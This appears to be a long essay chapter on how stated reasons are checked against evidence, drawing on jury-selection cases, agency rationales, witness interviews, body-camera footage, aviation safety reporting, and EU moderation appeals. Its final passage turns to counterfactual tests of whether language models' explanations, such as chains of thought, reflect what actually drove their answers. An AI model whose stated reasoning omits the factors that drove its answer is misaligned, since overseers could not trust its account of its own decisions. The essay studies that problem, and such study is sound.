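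At the Supreme Court, Georgia offered a new explanation. It said the prosecutors had tracked race so carefully because *Batson* was only months old and they wanted to be able to defend themselves against accusations. Lawyers do prepare for objections, but the justices rejected this explanation, partly because nobody had mentioned it in almost thirty years of litigation and partly because an N appeared beside every Black candidate's name. The investigator said the N marked candidates the prosecution meant to dismiss.

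### When there are no notes

Most defendants never see the prosecution's file, but judges can still compare the stated reason with the prosecutor's treatment of other candidates, as the Supreme Court set out in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). If the reason applies just as well to a similar white candidate whom the prosecutor accepted, that is evidence of discrimination. Judges can also check the prosecutor's claims against the transcript and look for a main reason that changes from one hearing to the next. These checks were all possible in Foster's case without the notes. Lanier accepted a white man, Billy Graves, who had a 17-year-old son. When the lawyers asked whether Foster's age would affect their sentencing decision, Hood said "None whatsoever" and Graves said "probably so".

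This comparison is a rough counterfactual test because it uses another juror in place of the same juror with a different race. No two jurors are identical, so a prosecutor can nearly always point to some difference, as Georgia did when it pointed out that Graves's son had no conviction. The test also needs a white candidate who resembles the dismissed one, and a small pool may not include one.

Comparing a prosecutor's decisions about different jurors can expose a double standard even when his manner suggests honesty. He may sincerely find a Black juror's articles about the police more worrying than a white juror's, and so come across as honest. Yet *Batson* requires proof of deliberate discrimination, which he may not have committed. Washington State changed its own rule in 2018 so that a judge must refuse a dismissal if an objective observer could see race as a factor in it, without having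 to determine the prosecutor's motive.

### Reasons fixed in advance

American courts judge a government agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and ignore better ones that its lawyers think of later. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The Supreme Court held that the earlier court decisions the Commission had relied on did not support its order. The Court refused to consider the other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered, and sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience of such reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

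The *Chenery* rule removes one source of unfaithful explanations, the lawyer who has to defend a decision someone else made. It also encourages agencies to work out their reasons before acting. But it can't guarantee that the reasons an agency writes down at the time are its real ones, because an agency that knows which documents a court will read can write them with the court in mind.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for deciding to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, against the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts. Ross said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the evidence showed that Ross had pursued the question before the Justice Department asked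 for it, and that he had solicited the department's request letter himself.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the stated rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained" but contrived. The Court voted five to four to send the decision back for a genuine explanation, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question. Applying *Chenery* alone would not have exposed Ross's rationale as contrived, because he had given it in writing at the time. The challengers needed evidence from outside the official file, which courts don't normally consider.

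The dissenting justices thought the Court should not have intervened. Clarence Thomas pointed out that it had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. The Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) endorses this objection. Samuel Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. Officials often take office already wanting a policy and then look for arguments to support it, and if that were enough to invalidate a decision, courts would have to strike down most of them.

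The majority replied that the law requires explanations so that courts and the public can scrutinise "genuine justifications", as quoted in Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. This is the better argument where accountability is concerned, because showing that the data weren't needed for the Voting Rights Act would not have changed a decision that never depended on the Act. But courts will rarely have enough evidence to find that a stated reason wasn't the real one, so an official who leaves fewer traces than Ross did will probably get away with giving a false reason.

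### Asking what happened before asking why

After an accident, investigators often have to start with the people involved. A careful interviewer asks what they saw, heard, expected and did, in order, and asks why only after that account is complete. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police leaders, recommends a "perceptual interview" of this kind after shootings and other critical incidents. The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* describes how it works. Officers first say what they saw, heard, felt and believed, and what they had experienced before arriving. They watch the body-camera video only after that, and then clarify their statement.

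The order matters because, as Ericsson and Simon warned, a question like "Why did you shut down that engine?" invites the pilot to theorize. It can also sound like an accusation, which gives him a reason to defend himself. Expectations are worth asking about separately because they affect how people read ambiguous signs. A pilot who already thinks the right engine is failing may see a flickering gauge as confirmation.

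By the time of the interview, everyone knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This hindsight bias affects both sides of an interview. The pilot may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were, and the investigator may find it hard to believe that the pilot missed them.

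An interviewer's wording can also change what a witness remembers. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and used "hit" instead for another group. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed into" said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit", though the film showed none. "What did you look at next?" is therefore a safer question than "Did you check the vibration gauge?", from which the pilot could infer that the gauge was important.

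In the 1980s, psychologists developed the cognitive interview, which combines several ways of helping cooperative witnesses remember. The interviewer asks the witness to return mentally to the scene, recalling its sounds and how she felt, and to report everything, even fragments that seem trivial. The witness may then go through the events in a different order or describe them from another position. Later versions put more emphasis on building rapport, asking open questions and letting the witness talk without interruption.

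In 2010, Memon, Meissner and Fraser pooled 25 years of experiments and found that the cognitive interview greatly increased the number of correct details, with a small increase in wrong ones. The proportion of correct details barely changes. An earlier pooling of the experiments put it at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for standard ones. If a standard interview produced 40 details and a cognitive interview 60, those rates would give the investigator about 51 correct details instead of 33, and 9 wrong ones instead of 7. The extra correct details are worth the extra errors to someone who can check each lead, but less so to a court that has only the witness's word.

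Part of the gain may come from greater willingness to report details rather than better memory. Horry and colleagues (2020), reviewing a written version that witnesses complete by themselves, note that it too tends to produce more correct and more incorrect details. They suggest that people require less certainty before reporting something. Accuracy can also be much lower outside the laboratory. *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest* notes that 42% of the attributes eyewitnesses reported after the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh were wrong.

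When experimenters interview witnesses twice, the witnesses often recall new details the second time, with little loss of accuracy, so an investigator shouldn't treat a late detail as a sign of lying. Lanier's change of story about the juror Hood was different. He had mentioned both the son and the church from the start, and later changed his account of which one decided the matter.

Nearly all this research measures how accurately people report events. The experimenter can check a film or script to see whether a thief's jacket was blue. No such record shows why a witness opened the door to him, so the experiments don't show that a cognitive interview makes people more accurate about their reasons. *Interview Data*, a slide on pilots' accounts of their last flight, argues that speakers can be mistaken about what happened but not about the concepts they use to make sense of it. An account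 is therefore useful for learning how pilots think about flying in general, but much less useful for learning why one of them made a particular choice, because he may have started using those concepts only when asked to explain it.

### Statements set beside the video

Body-worn cameras have made it easier to check police officers' accounts. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Discrepancy between images and official police reports* describes a Dutch case in which a court acquitted a defendant based on footage that differed from the sworn police report. Similar discrepancies, which the court called "alarming", appear in other published Dutch rulings.

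*Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy* (Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues, 2015) tested how often honest officers get things wrong. Eleven officers responded to a staged domestic dispute that led to a struggle with a training dummy. After two more staged calls, they wrote a report on the dispute from memory, then watched their own footage and amended the report. Each officer corrected an average of 2.6 minor, 5.4 moderate and 0.9 major errors. In 21 of the errors across all the reports, officers had left out, miscounted or misordered things such as uses of force, warnings and signs of compliance.

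The officers had little to gain by misreporting a fight with a dummy, so most of these errors were probably honest. But the study was small, and TASER, which made the cameras, funded it. Dawes and colleagues also cite an earlier study of law-enforcement trainees in a stressful exercise. Only 43% accurately recalled where their shots had landed, and only 57% remembered when the situation had justified lethal force. A report that contradicts a video is therefore weaker evidence of lying than it seems.

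Larger studies disagree about how much watching the footage helps. The Department of Justice describes an experiment with 362 police recruits in which those who reviewed their recordings made fewer factual errors, and another with 51 officers in which reviewing added detail but made no significant difference to accuracy. *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020) gives the clearest account of what people gain and lose from watching. In that study, 97 students wore chest-mounted cameras while they witnessed a theft in virtual reality. A week later, half watched their own footage and half watched an unrelated video before completing a final statement.

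About 98% of the details were correct in statements by students who had seen their footage, compared with about 90% in the other students' statements. But the students who had seen their footage also reported proportionally fewer things that they had seen and the camera had missed. The students' heads had pointed, on average, 38 degrees away from their chests, so the camera could miss much of what they saw.

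Some of the students had written a first statement before watching the video, so the researchers could see what they changed afterward. On average, these students deleted 2.3 correct details and only 0.7 incorrect ones, though they also added more than ten correct ones. Adams and colleagues can't tell whether the video altered the students' memories or made them reluctant to report what it didn't confirm. Writing a statement first did not stop students from deleting correct details from the final version, so an investigator who wants those details has to keep the original.

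Vredeveldt and colleagues recommend much the same after an experiment in which about 100 Dutch officers took part in a training exercise in pairs. Officers who wrote a report and then revised it using the footage made it more accurate and complete. In the online magazine Police1, Vredeveldt and Kesteloo say that officers should keep the first report, mark each change and note the time in the footage that prompted it. *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory* (2025) gives a more general reason to protect first accounts: the first test of an uncontaminated memory is far more reliable than researchers used to think.

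The argument for taking a statement before the officer watches the video is even stronger when investigators want to know what he believed. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts ask whether the force would have seemed justified to a reasonable officer who knew only what could be known at that moment. Suppose the camera recorded a gun on a table, but the officer didn't notice it. After watching the video, he may sincerely remember the gun, or he may falsely claim that he fired because of it. In both cases, his report will match the recording better than an honest report from memory would have, but it will be less faithful to what he believed when he fired.

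If an officer watches the video before explaining a shooting, a match between his account and the video is almost no evidence of what he saw at the time, since he would mention the gun either way. The Department of Justice found only one study that directly tested how footage affects officers' memories. In 2022, Pezdek and colleagues put 61 officers through shooting simulations and let some of them watch the video before answering questions a second time. Watching generally made their memory of events more accurate, but it also changed what they remembered about their own state of mind. The researchers could check memories of events against the video but had no record of the officers' thoughts, so they could show that those memories had changed but not which version was right.

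Police departments have been moving towards taking an officer's statement before the officer watches the footage. The share that let officers watch before making a statement about a critical incident fell from roughly 92% to 56% in about ten years, although the surveys covered somewhat different departments. The Major Cities Chiefs Association (2024) favours letting officers watch first. It cites a study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, 94% of whom reported altered perceptions before or while they fired. That is a good reason to let officers correct their reports, but it doesn't show that they need to watch the footage before giving any account. Farber (2024), who argues that officers should write their reports before watching, points out that police departments design these policies themselves.

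Recordings don't show the whole truth either. Officers may switch the camera on late, or an arm holding a gun may block its view. The Department of Justice notes that a chest-height camera makes a suspect look larger than an eye-level camera does. People who only watch a recording of a simulated shooting also give different answers from the officers who took part in it, both about what happened and about what the officer was thinking.

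Aviation has used recorders for much longer. *The Role of Aircraft Recorders in Human Performance Investigations* (1983) says that attempts to explain pilots' errors were largely speculative before large airliners carried recorders. The 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, which killed 47 people, shows how much recorders can reveal. The left engine had failed, but the crew shut down the right one. One recorder preserved the vibration in the left engine. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, another recorded the first officer starting to say the left and then saying the right.

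The captain later told investigators that he had suspected the right engine because smoke seemed to be coming from the passenger cabin, and because of how he understood the air-conditioning to work. Investigators could check that understanding against the aircraft's design, and it was wrong, because the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. But unless he had mentioned the smoke theory aloud, no recorder could show whether he thought of it before the shutdown or when explaining it afterwards. Correcting pilots' knowledge of the air-conditioning would be sensible in either case, but it would prevent a repeat only if the theory had influenced him.

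### What protection buys

Investigators can compare statements with recordings only if they know that an incident happened. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to a NASA (2021) presentation on the history of safety reporting, the crew told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

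The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report incidents voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, offers them confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement, according to its *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA, which can't punish a pilot, receives the reports and removes the names. According to the flight-training site Boldmethod, NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of submission, and destroys the original report.

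Protecting people who report their mistakes gives them less reason to hide them. A pilot who misread an altitude and got away with it has no reason to tell his regulator, but he may tell NASA, and often he is the only person who could report it. Protection doesn't prevent honest error, so his report may be frank and still wrong about the cause.

The immunity covers inadvertent violations but not deliberate ones, and it excludes crimes and accidents. A pilot who knowingly broke a rule therefore has reason to stay silent or to describe the violation as a mistake. The reports are likely to be more accurate about what happened than about whether it was deliberate.

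Confidentiality also makes the reports harder to check. Once NASA has removed the names and destroyed the original, an outside investigator can't go back to the pilot with the cockpit recording or find out that the pilot has reported the same mistake five times. Courts and disciplinary bodies can't use the report to decide who should answer for an incident, because they need the information that NASA has to remove to keep people reporting. A regulator that wants both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible therefore needs a separate investigation for the punishment.

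Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't reliably show how many incidents occurred. If crews report 10% of 100 near misses at one airport and half of 30 at another, the second airport will have more reports (15 versus 10) despite having fewer near misses. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference article, warns that people often treat the system's database as statistically valid when it isn't. Some airlines also encourage crews to file a report when flight-data monitoring software raises an alert, which could skew the database towards events that machines can already detect.

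The accuracy of an explanation doesn't matter much when the question is whether a particular mistake is possible. One report from the United crew, passed to other airlines, would have shown that pilots could misunderstand the approach to Dulles. It would have been just as useful if the crew had been wrong about why they did.

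## Moderation appeals and the reasons platforms give

Large online platforms restrict too many posts and accounts for anyone to investigate each case as a court or an accident inquiry would. The European Union (EU) instead requires them to give the user a reason for almost every restriction, and the user can appeal. An appeal can therefore contain two after-the-fact explanations, the platform's for restricting the post and the user's for publishing it.

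### From removal to outside review

The woman in the earlier example posted a video of a beating and says she wanted to condemn the violence. An automated filter or another user flags the video, and software or a human reviewer decides to remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has covered the largest platforms since August 2023 and others since February 2024, governs what happens next.

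Article 17 requires the platform to send her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The platform must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, including whether it acted on a complaint and whether it used automation to find the video or decide what to do about it. It must also cite the relevant law or platform rule, explain why the video breaks it, and tell her how to challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform makes a post less visible, stops payments to a user or suspends an account. The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms.

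Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't leave the review entirely to software, and it has to reverse its decision if her complaint gives it good enough reason to think the video broke no rule. People who reported someone else's post can use the same system if the platform leaves the post up.

Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must deal with this body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body based in Dublin, describes its process in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour.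 The process took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

An outside reviewer can test the platform's justification by watching the video and reading the rule. Only the parts of the statement about complaints and automation explain how the decision was made, and the reviewer can't check those by watching the video. The woman's statement that she meant to condemn the violence is also about a cause, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the video whether it is true.

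### What users say they meant

Users' intentions matter in appeals because many rules have exceptions that depend on intent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed a comment containing a user's adaptation of a popular cartoon about an impossible choice between two buttons. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labeled the buttons with claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that its victims were terrorists who had deserved it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, overturned the removal in 2021. A majority thought the comment fell under the exception for posts that condemn hatred or raise awareness of it.

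The Board also recommended that Meta let users point to such an exception when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the option reached Facebook in August 2023 and Instagram that November. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* reports that in February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate-speech rules. Eight in ten used the new option, and of those, a third chose "it was a joke" and a fifth chose "to raise awareness". So people said they were joking in at least 1.8 million appeals that month. It isn't clear that all the appeals were about hate speech, though, because Meta gives a similar total of 7.3 million and describes the option as applying to any policy.

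These figures show which reasons people selected, which may differ from their reasons for posting. Users can see from a list of acceptable purposes which answers could help their appeal. A pilot who reports his own mistake to NASA gets some protection in return, but a user who admits that she meant an insult will probably lose her appeal. Suppose, using invented figures, that "it was a joke" is chosen by 60% of users who were joking and 30% of those who were serious. That choice would have a likelihood ratio of 2, so a reviewer who started at even odds should now think it about 67% likely that the user was joking. Nobody seems to have published the real percentages.

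A doubtful reason can still help a reviewer who can check it against the post. A reviewer who missed the point of the two-buttons cartoon may see it once the user says it was satire, whether or not that user is generally honest. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the option with limiting the wrongful removal of satirical posts. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing similar appeals with and without the option, not just counting users' selections.

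Many posts don't reveal their purpose even on a second look. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian People and the Armenian Genocide* reports that the academics, journalists and comedians the company consulted about satire said that "intent is key", though hard to assess. No published study appears to check the intentions users state on appeal against independent evidence of what they meant when they posted. Such evidence often exists in the first version of a caption, a message sent with a video or a reply to an early comment, all written before the user had a removal to contest. Platforms hold much of this material, and a study could compare it with the reasons users later gave.

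Users have had little opportunity to submit such evidence themselves. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let people challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users couldn't explain why they were appealing or supply evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). This finding and Meta's account of its new option could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a user who can only choose "it was a joke" from a list can't explain the joke. Meta disputed the findings (Tar, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*, 2025).

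The case ended with commitments from Meta and no final finding of breach. The Commission made the commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to implement them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files. The files may prove more useful than the explanation, since users can write anything after losing a post. A file might preserve something the user wrote before the dispute began, if the reviewer can establish that it's genuine.

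### Making banned users explain themselves

Asking for a fuller explanation also affects who bothers to appeal. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a photo-sharing community of over 29 million people on Reddit. Banned users can appeal by replying to the message that announces the ban. Moderators from this and other communities told the researchers that they were more likely to grant an appeal if the user apologised or made an effort to explain what had happened. They also looked through the user's other posts, partly because sarcasm can be hard to recognise from a single comment.

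Over four months in 2022, the researchers randomly divided 880 people who appealed against permanent bans into two groups. The appeals of 438 people went straight to the moderators as usual. An automated program asked the other 442 to fill in a form and hid their appeals until they did. The form asked them to copy out the reason for the ban and put the rule into their own words. It also asked them to describe their behaviour and what led to it, and to say whether they would act differently in future. Finally, they picked out which of five comments they thought the community should allow.

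Only 131 of the 442 completed the form, although half of those who did needed less than five minutes. The moderators therefore read 70% fewer appeals from this group but granted almost as many, 42 compared with 48 from the group that had no form. Of the people whose first message was abusive, 9% completed the form, compared with 33% of the rest. The researchers also trained a statistical model on 6,543 older appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. People whose appeals the model gave a higher chance of success were more likely to finish the form.

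So the form seems mainly to have deterred people whose appeals would have failed anyway, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it also deterred people who would have won. The share of people who won their appeals was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it, and the usual margin of error allows for a fall of up to about five percentage points, or nearly half of the successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues suggest that people whose first language isn't English may have dropped out because they found the questions harder.

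The experiment measured success by the moderators' decisions and did not test whether the answers were true. The moderators favoured effort and regret, which a user can fake. One moderator worried that the questions would become much less useful once people worked out which answers worked and prepared them. That was in the early 2020s, and a language model can now write a remorseful reply in seconds.

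None of the people whose appeals succeeded was banned again during the experiment, which is the nearest thing to a check on their sincerity. This is encouraging, although the moderators watched them for four months at most. It is also better evidence about their promises than about their explanations, since someone can give a false reason for breaking a rule and still behave well afterwards.

In a small trial beforehand, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form answered that they did not know why they had been banned, even though the moderators' message announcing the ban had given the reason. The researchers therefore added the instruction to copy out the reason.

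### What the platforms' own records say

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms submitted to the Commission's database in the first 100 days. They compared these statements with the summary reports on moderation that the DSA also requires.

Many of the stated grounds were vague. Platforms can list several categories of violation and add keywords to narrow them down, but they almost never did. On every platform, the most common category was either "pornography or sexualized content" or "scope of platform service", a broad heading that covers several unrelated things, including nudity. Two platforms could therefore remove the same photograph and file it under different headings, and a reader of the database could not tell whether they had applied different rules or only described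 them differently. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the post.

*Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of 131 million statements from November 2023, concluded that the database's structure gives platforms a lot of discretion over how much to disclose. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), research on social media has found that platforms formally comply but omit many optional details that would be informative. The notices users receive may be more informative, since the database has to exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out. That study graded 25 published statements from different platforms on what they record but did not examine the versions sent to users, so a vague entry in the database doesn't prove that the user got a vague explanation.

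The entries on automation are more revealing because they record whether software or a person made the decision, which is part of what caused it. Trujillo and colleagues found large differences between the platforms' two sets of figures.

| Platform | Summary report | Statements of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | No automation in any statement |
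| Facebook | 94% of removed content removed automatically | No fully automated decisions, 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 98% of removed content removed automatically | No fully automated decisions, 93% partially automated |
| TikTok | 45% of removed content, excluding advertisements, removed automatically | 95% automated |

The two sets of figures cover different periods, in some cases with little overlap, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. Meta's numbers agree if the company counted fully automated decisions as "partially automated". Meta may simply have filled in the form loosely, but a user who reads "partially" will reasonably assume that a person looked at her post.

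X's statements are harder to defend. Almost all of them (99.8%) classed the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and every one dated the decision to the day the content appeared, so they look more like default values on a form than descriptions of individual decisions. X also submitted only 466,000 statements in 100 days, although its summary report counted about two million actions over 54 days.

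X's statements show less automation than its summary report, while TikTok's show more, so the errors don't all make the platforms look better. A mismatch means that one of the two accounts is wrong or that they use different definitions of automation, but it doesn't show which account to believe. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms do not clearly explain how they compile their summary reports. Because the same company produces both accounts, even perfect agreement would be only modest evidence that the statements were true. To find out whether a person had seen a particular post, a regulator would need the moderation system's logs.

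These figures are from 2023, when the database was new, and platforms may have become more careful since. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people deserve to know whether a person or a machine removed their post. A user who knows it was a machine has good reason to suspect that it missed the context, and can supply that context in her appeal.

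### Cross-check

An outside reviewer who receives the post, the rule and the platform's reasons may still know nothing about how the platform decided. The Oversight Board discovered this in 2021, when it learned that Facebook (now Meta) had a system called cross-check.

Facebook's cross-check system gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users additional review before the company enforced its rules against them. The Wall Street Journal described the system in September 2021, using leaked company documents. It reported that the system covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and it quoted an internal review: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

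By then, the Board had decided its best-known case, on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook had referred the case to the Board and asked for advice on suspending political leaders, but it mentioned cross-check only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary moderation process. When the Board later recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public, the company replied that the system applied to only a "small number of decisions".

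In October 2021, the Board said that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check. It called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable and said the company had given it incomplete information on other occasions. Facebook conceded that its phrase about a small number of decisions could mislead, and said the number had seemed small to teams that handled millions of decisions a day. That may well explain the wording, but it still misled the Board about how much the system mattered.

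The staff who prepared the referral may have thought the system irrelevant, or not thought of it at all, so the episode doesn't prove that anyone at Facebook set out to deceive the Board. But the Board could not have learned that prominent users had a separate process by reading Trump's posts and Facebook's rules, however carefully. It learned that the process existed by asking a narrow factual question about what had happened to the account, and it learned the scale of the process from the leak.

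Facebook, by then renamed Meta, also told the Board that cross-check was meant to advance its human rights commitments. In December 2022, after a longer inquiry, the Board concluded that cross-check appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Because cross-check was a standing system, the Board could compare its stated purpose with its criteria for who received extra review and what happened to their posts in the meantime. There is much less to compare when a platform explains a single removal.

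### How often reviewers side with users

Published reversal rates range from about 30% to about 90%, largely because they count different things. The lowest comes from the platforms' internal reviews. According to Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), all platforms in the EU together reversed nearly 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users contested. These figures combine removals, account suspensions and reductions in visibility, and they don't show how Meta or any other single company performed.

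The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) has the highest reversal rate. The Board overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of 53 cases. But 29 of these were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta has already reversed that decision after learning that the Board might take the case. If all 29 count as reversals, the Board overturned about 19 of the other 24, or 79%.

The Board also chooses which cases to hear. In 2022, it received more than a million appeals and published 12 decisions, 75% of which overturned Meta. The Board, quoted in Gizmodo, said it deliberately selects cases that "raise underlying issues facing large numbers of users". This is a sensible approach for a body that can hear few cases, but it makes the Board's reversal rate very weak evidence about Meta's ordinary decisions.

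The rate at which Appeals Centre Europe disagrees with platforms depends on which decisions are counted. It made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It reviewed the content in 2,907 of them and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, which is 59% of the cases it reviewed but 17% of all its decisions. It decided the remaining 7,378 in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

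| Reviewer | Decisions counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal reviews (Pingen) | 165 million | About 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Oversight Board, 2023 | 53 | About 90% |

The Centre leads with the 59%, which is the right figure for its own judgments. News reports can blur the difference between those judgments and default decisions. After the Centre's first report in 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Centre had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, and explained further down that about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults. Nobody knows how the 7,378 later defaults would have gone on review. The platforms would have lost between 17% of all the disputes, if they had been right in every default, and 88%,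 if they had been wrong in every one.

The overturn rate also depends on the kind of dispute. The Centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a reported post up. It overturned about 35% of account suspensions, but platforms sent it the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. If platforms are more willing to send content when they expect to win, 35% understates how often the Centre would overturn suspensions across all eligible disputes. Another certified body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The two bodies may receive very different disputes, so the higher rate doesn't show that User Rights is more lenient.

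### The same 1,000 removals

Selection alone can move these rates a long way. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 10%. People are more likely to appeal if they think they have been wronged, and users appeal 60 of the 100 wrong removals and 90 of the 900 correct ones. If reviewers restore 45 of the wrongly removed posts and none of the others, they reverse 45 of the 150 appealed decisions, or 30%.

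That leaves 105 disappointed users, of whom 15 have a good case. Suppose nine of them go to an outside body, along with six of the other 90. If the body sees all the content and makes no mistakes, it overturns the platform's decision in nine of the 15 disputes, or 60%. Now suppose the platform sends the content for only five of the 15 disputes, and the body finds three of those five removals wrong. Users win the other ten by default, so they win 13 of 15 disputes, or 87%.

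The three rates are close to the real ones for internal review and for the Appeals Centre, even though nine out of ten of the platform's removals were correct. This doesn't mean that real platforms are right nine times out of ten, because every reversal rate would be the same if the platform had removed 300 of the 1,000 posts wrongly and users had still appealed only 60 of those removals and 90 of the correct ones. The additional 200 mistakes would all be among posts whose owners never appealed.

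A platform can also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. It could make appealing so easy that more people with hopeless cases do it, or tell its internal reviewers to reject more appeals. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to review a random sample of all removals, including uncontested ones, preferably without knowing what the platform had decided.

### A right decision and an honest reason

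Even a perfect reviewer would test the decision, not the motives of the people involved. If the Appeals Centre restores the video of the beating because its caption condemns the violence and the platform's rules allow that, the woman may still have posted it for entertainment and written the caption as cover. If the Centre upholds the removal because the footage is too graphic for any exception, she may still have told the truth about why she posted it.

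The platform's motives go untested in the same way, because a removal can stand if the post breaks the platform's policies, whatever prompted the removal. Under the *Chenery* rule, American agencies at least have to defend their decisions in court on the reasons they gave when they acted.

A reversal doesn't reveal the real reason either. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to the Appeals Centre that Facebook had removed an artistic nude photograph. The nipples in it were blurred, as Meta's rules require, so the Centre overturned the decision and Meta later restored the photograph. The result doesn't show whether a filter or a hurried reviewer missed the blurring, which Meta would need to know to prevent similar mistakes. When the cited rule clearly doesn't fit the post, ordinary error usually explains the removal as well as a hidden reason would.

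Appeals data are much better evidence about decisions, provided that one relies on counts more than rates. Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions in the EU. Not all of those were necessarily errors, but the count also leaves out errors that nobody appealed. The Appeals Centre reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after users reported them as hate speech, and found that 1,006 broke the platforms' own rules. That 70% rate is weak evidence about reported posts in general, because campaign groups had selected many of the posts. But the Centre judged each of the 1,006 to be a failure, and a platform could study them to find out which languages or kinds of abuse its moderation misses. In disputes submitted by digiQ, a Slovak group, the Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed, most of them about hate speech in Slovak.

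The data also show that platforms often don't cooperate with outside review. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from digiQ and two other groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, even when the user has provided all the details the platforms had agreed would be enough to identify it. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the suspended user wins her dispute by default but still has no way to learn whether the violation the platform cited existed.

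## Testing language models' explanations by changing the input

Researchers can run a counterfactual test on a language model by changing part of its input, then compare the result with the model's explanation. A platform that wants to know whether a caption affected a human reviewer's decision to remove a post can't show that reviewer the post again with a different caption and the same backlog.

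The model's explanation may be the chain of thought it writes before answering, the reasons it gives with its answer, or its reply to a later question. A model can mention a factor in one of these and omit it from another, so it matters which one a study tested.

### Planting a hint

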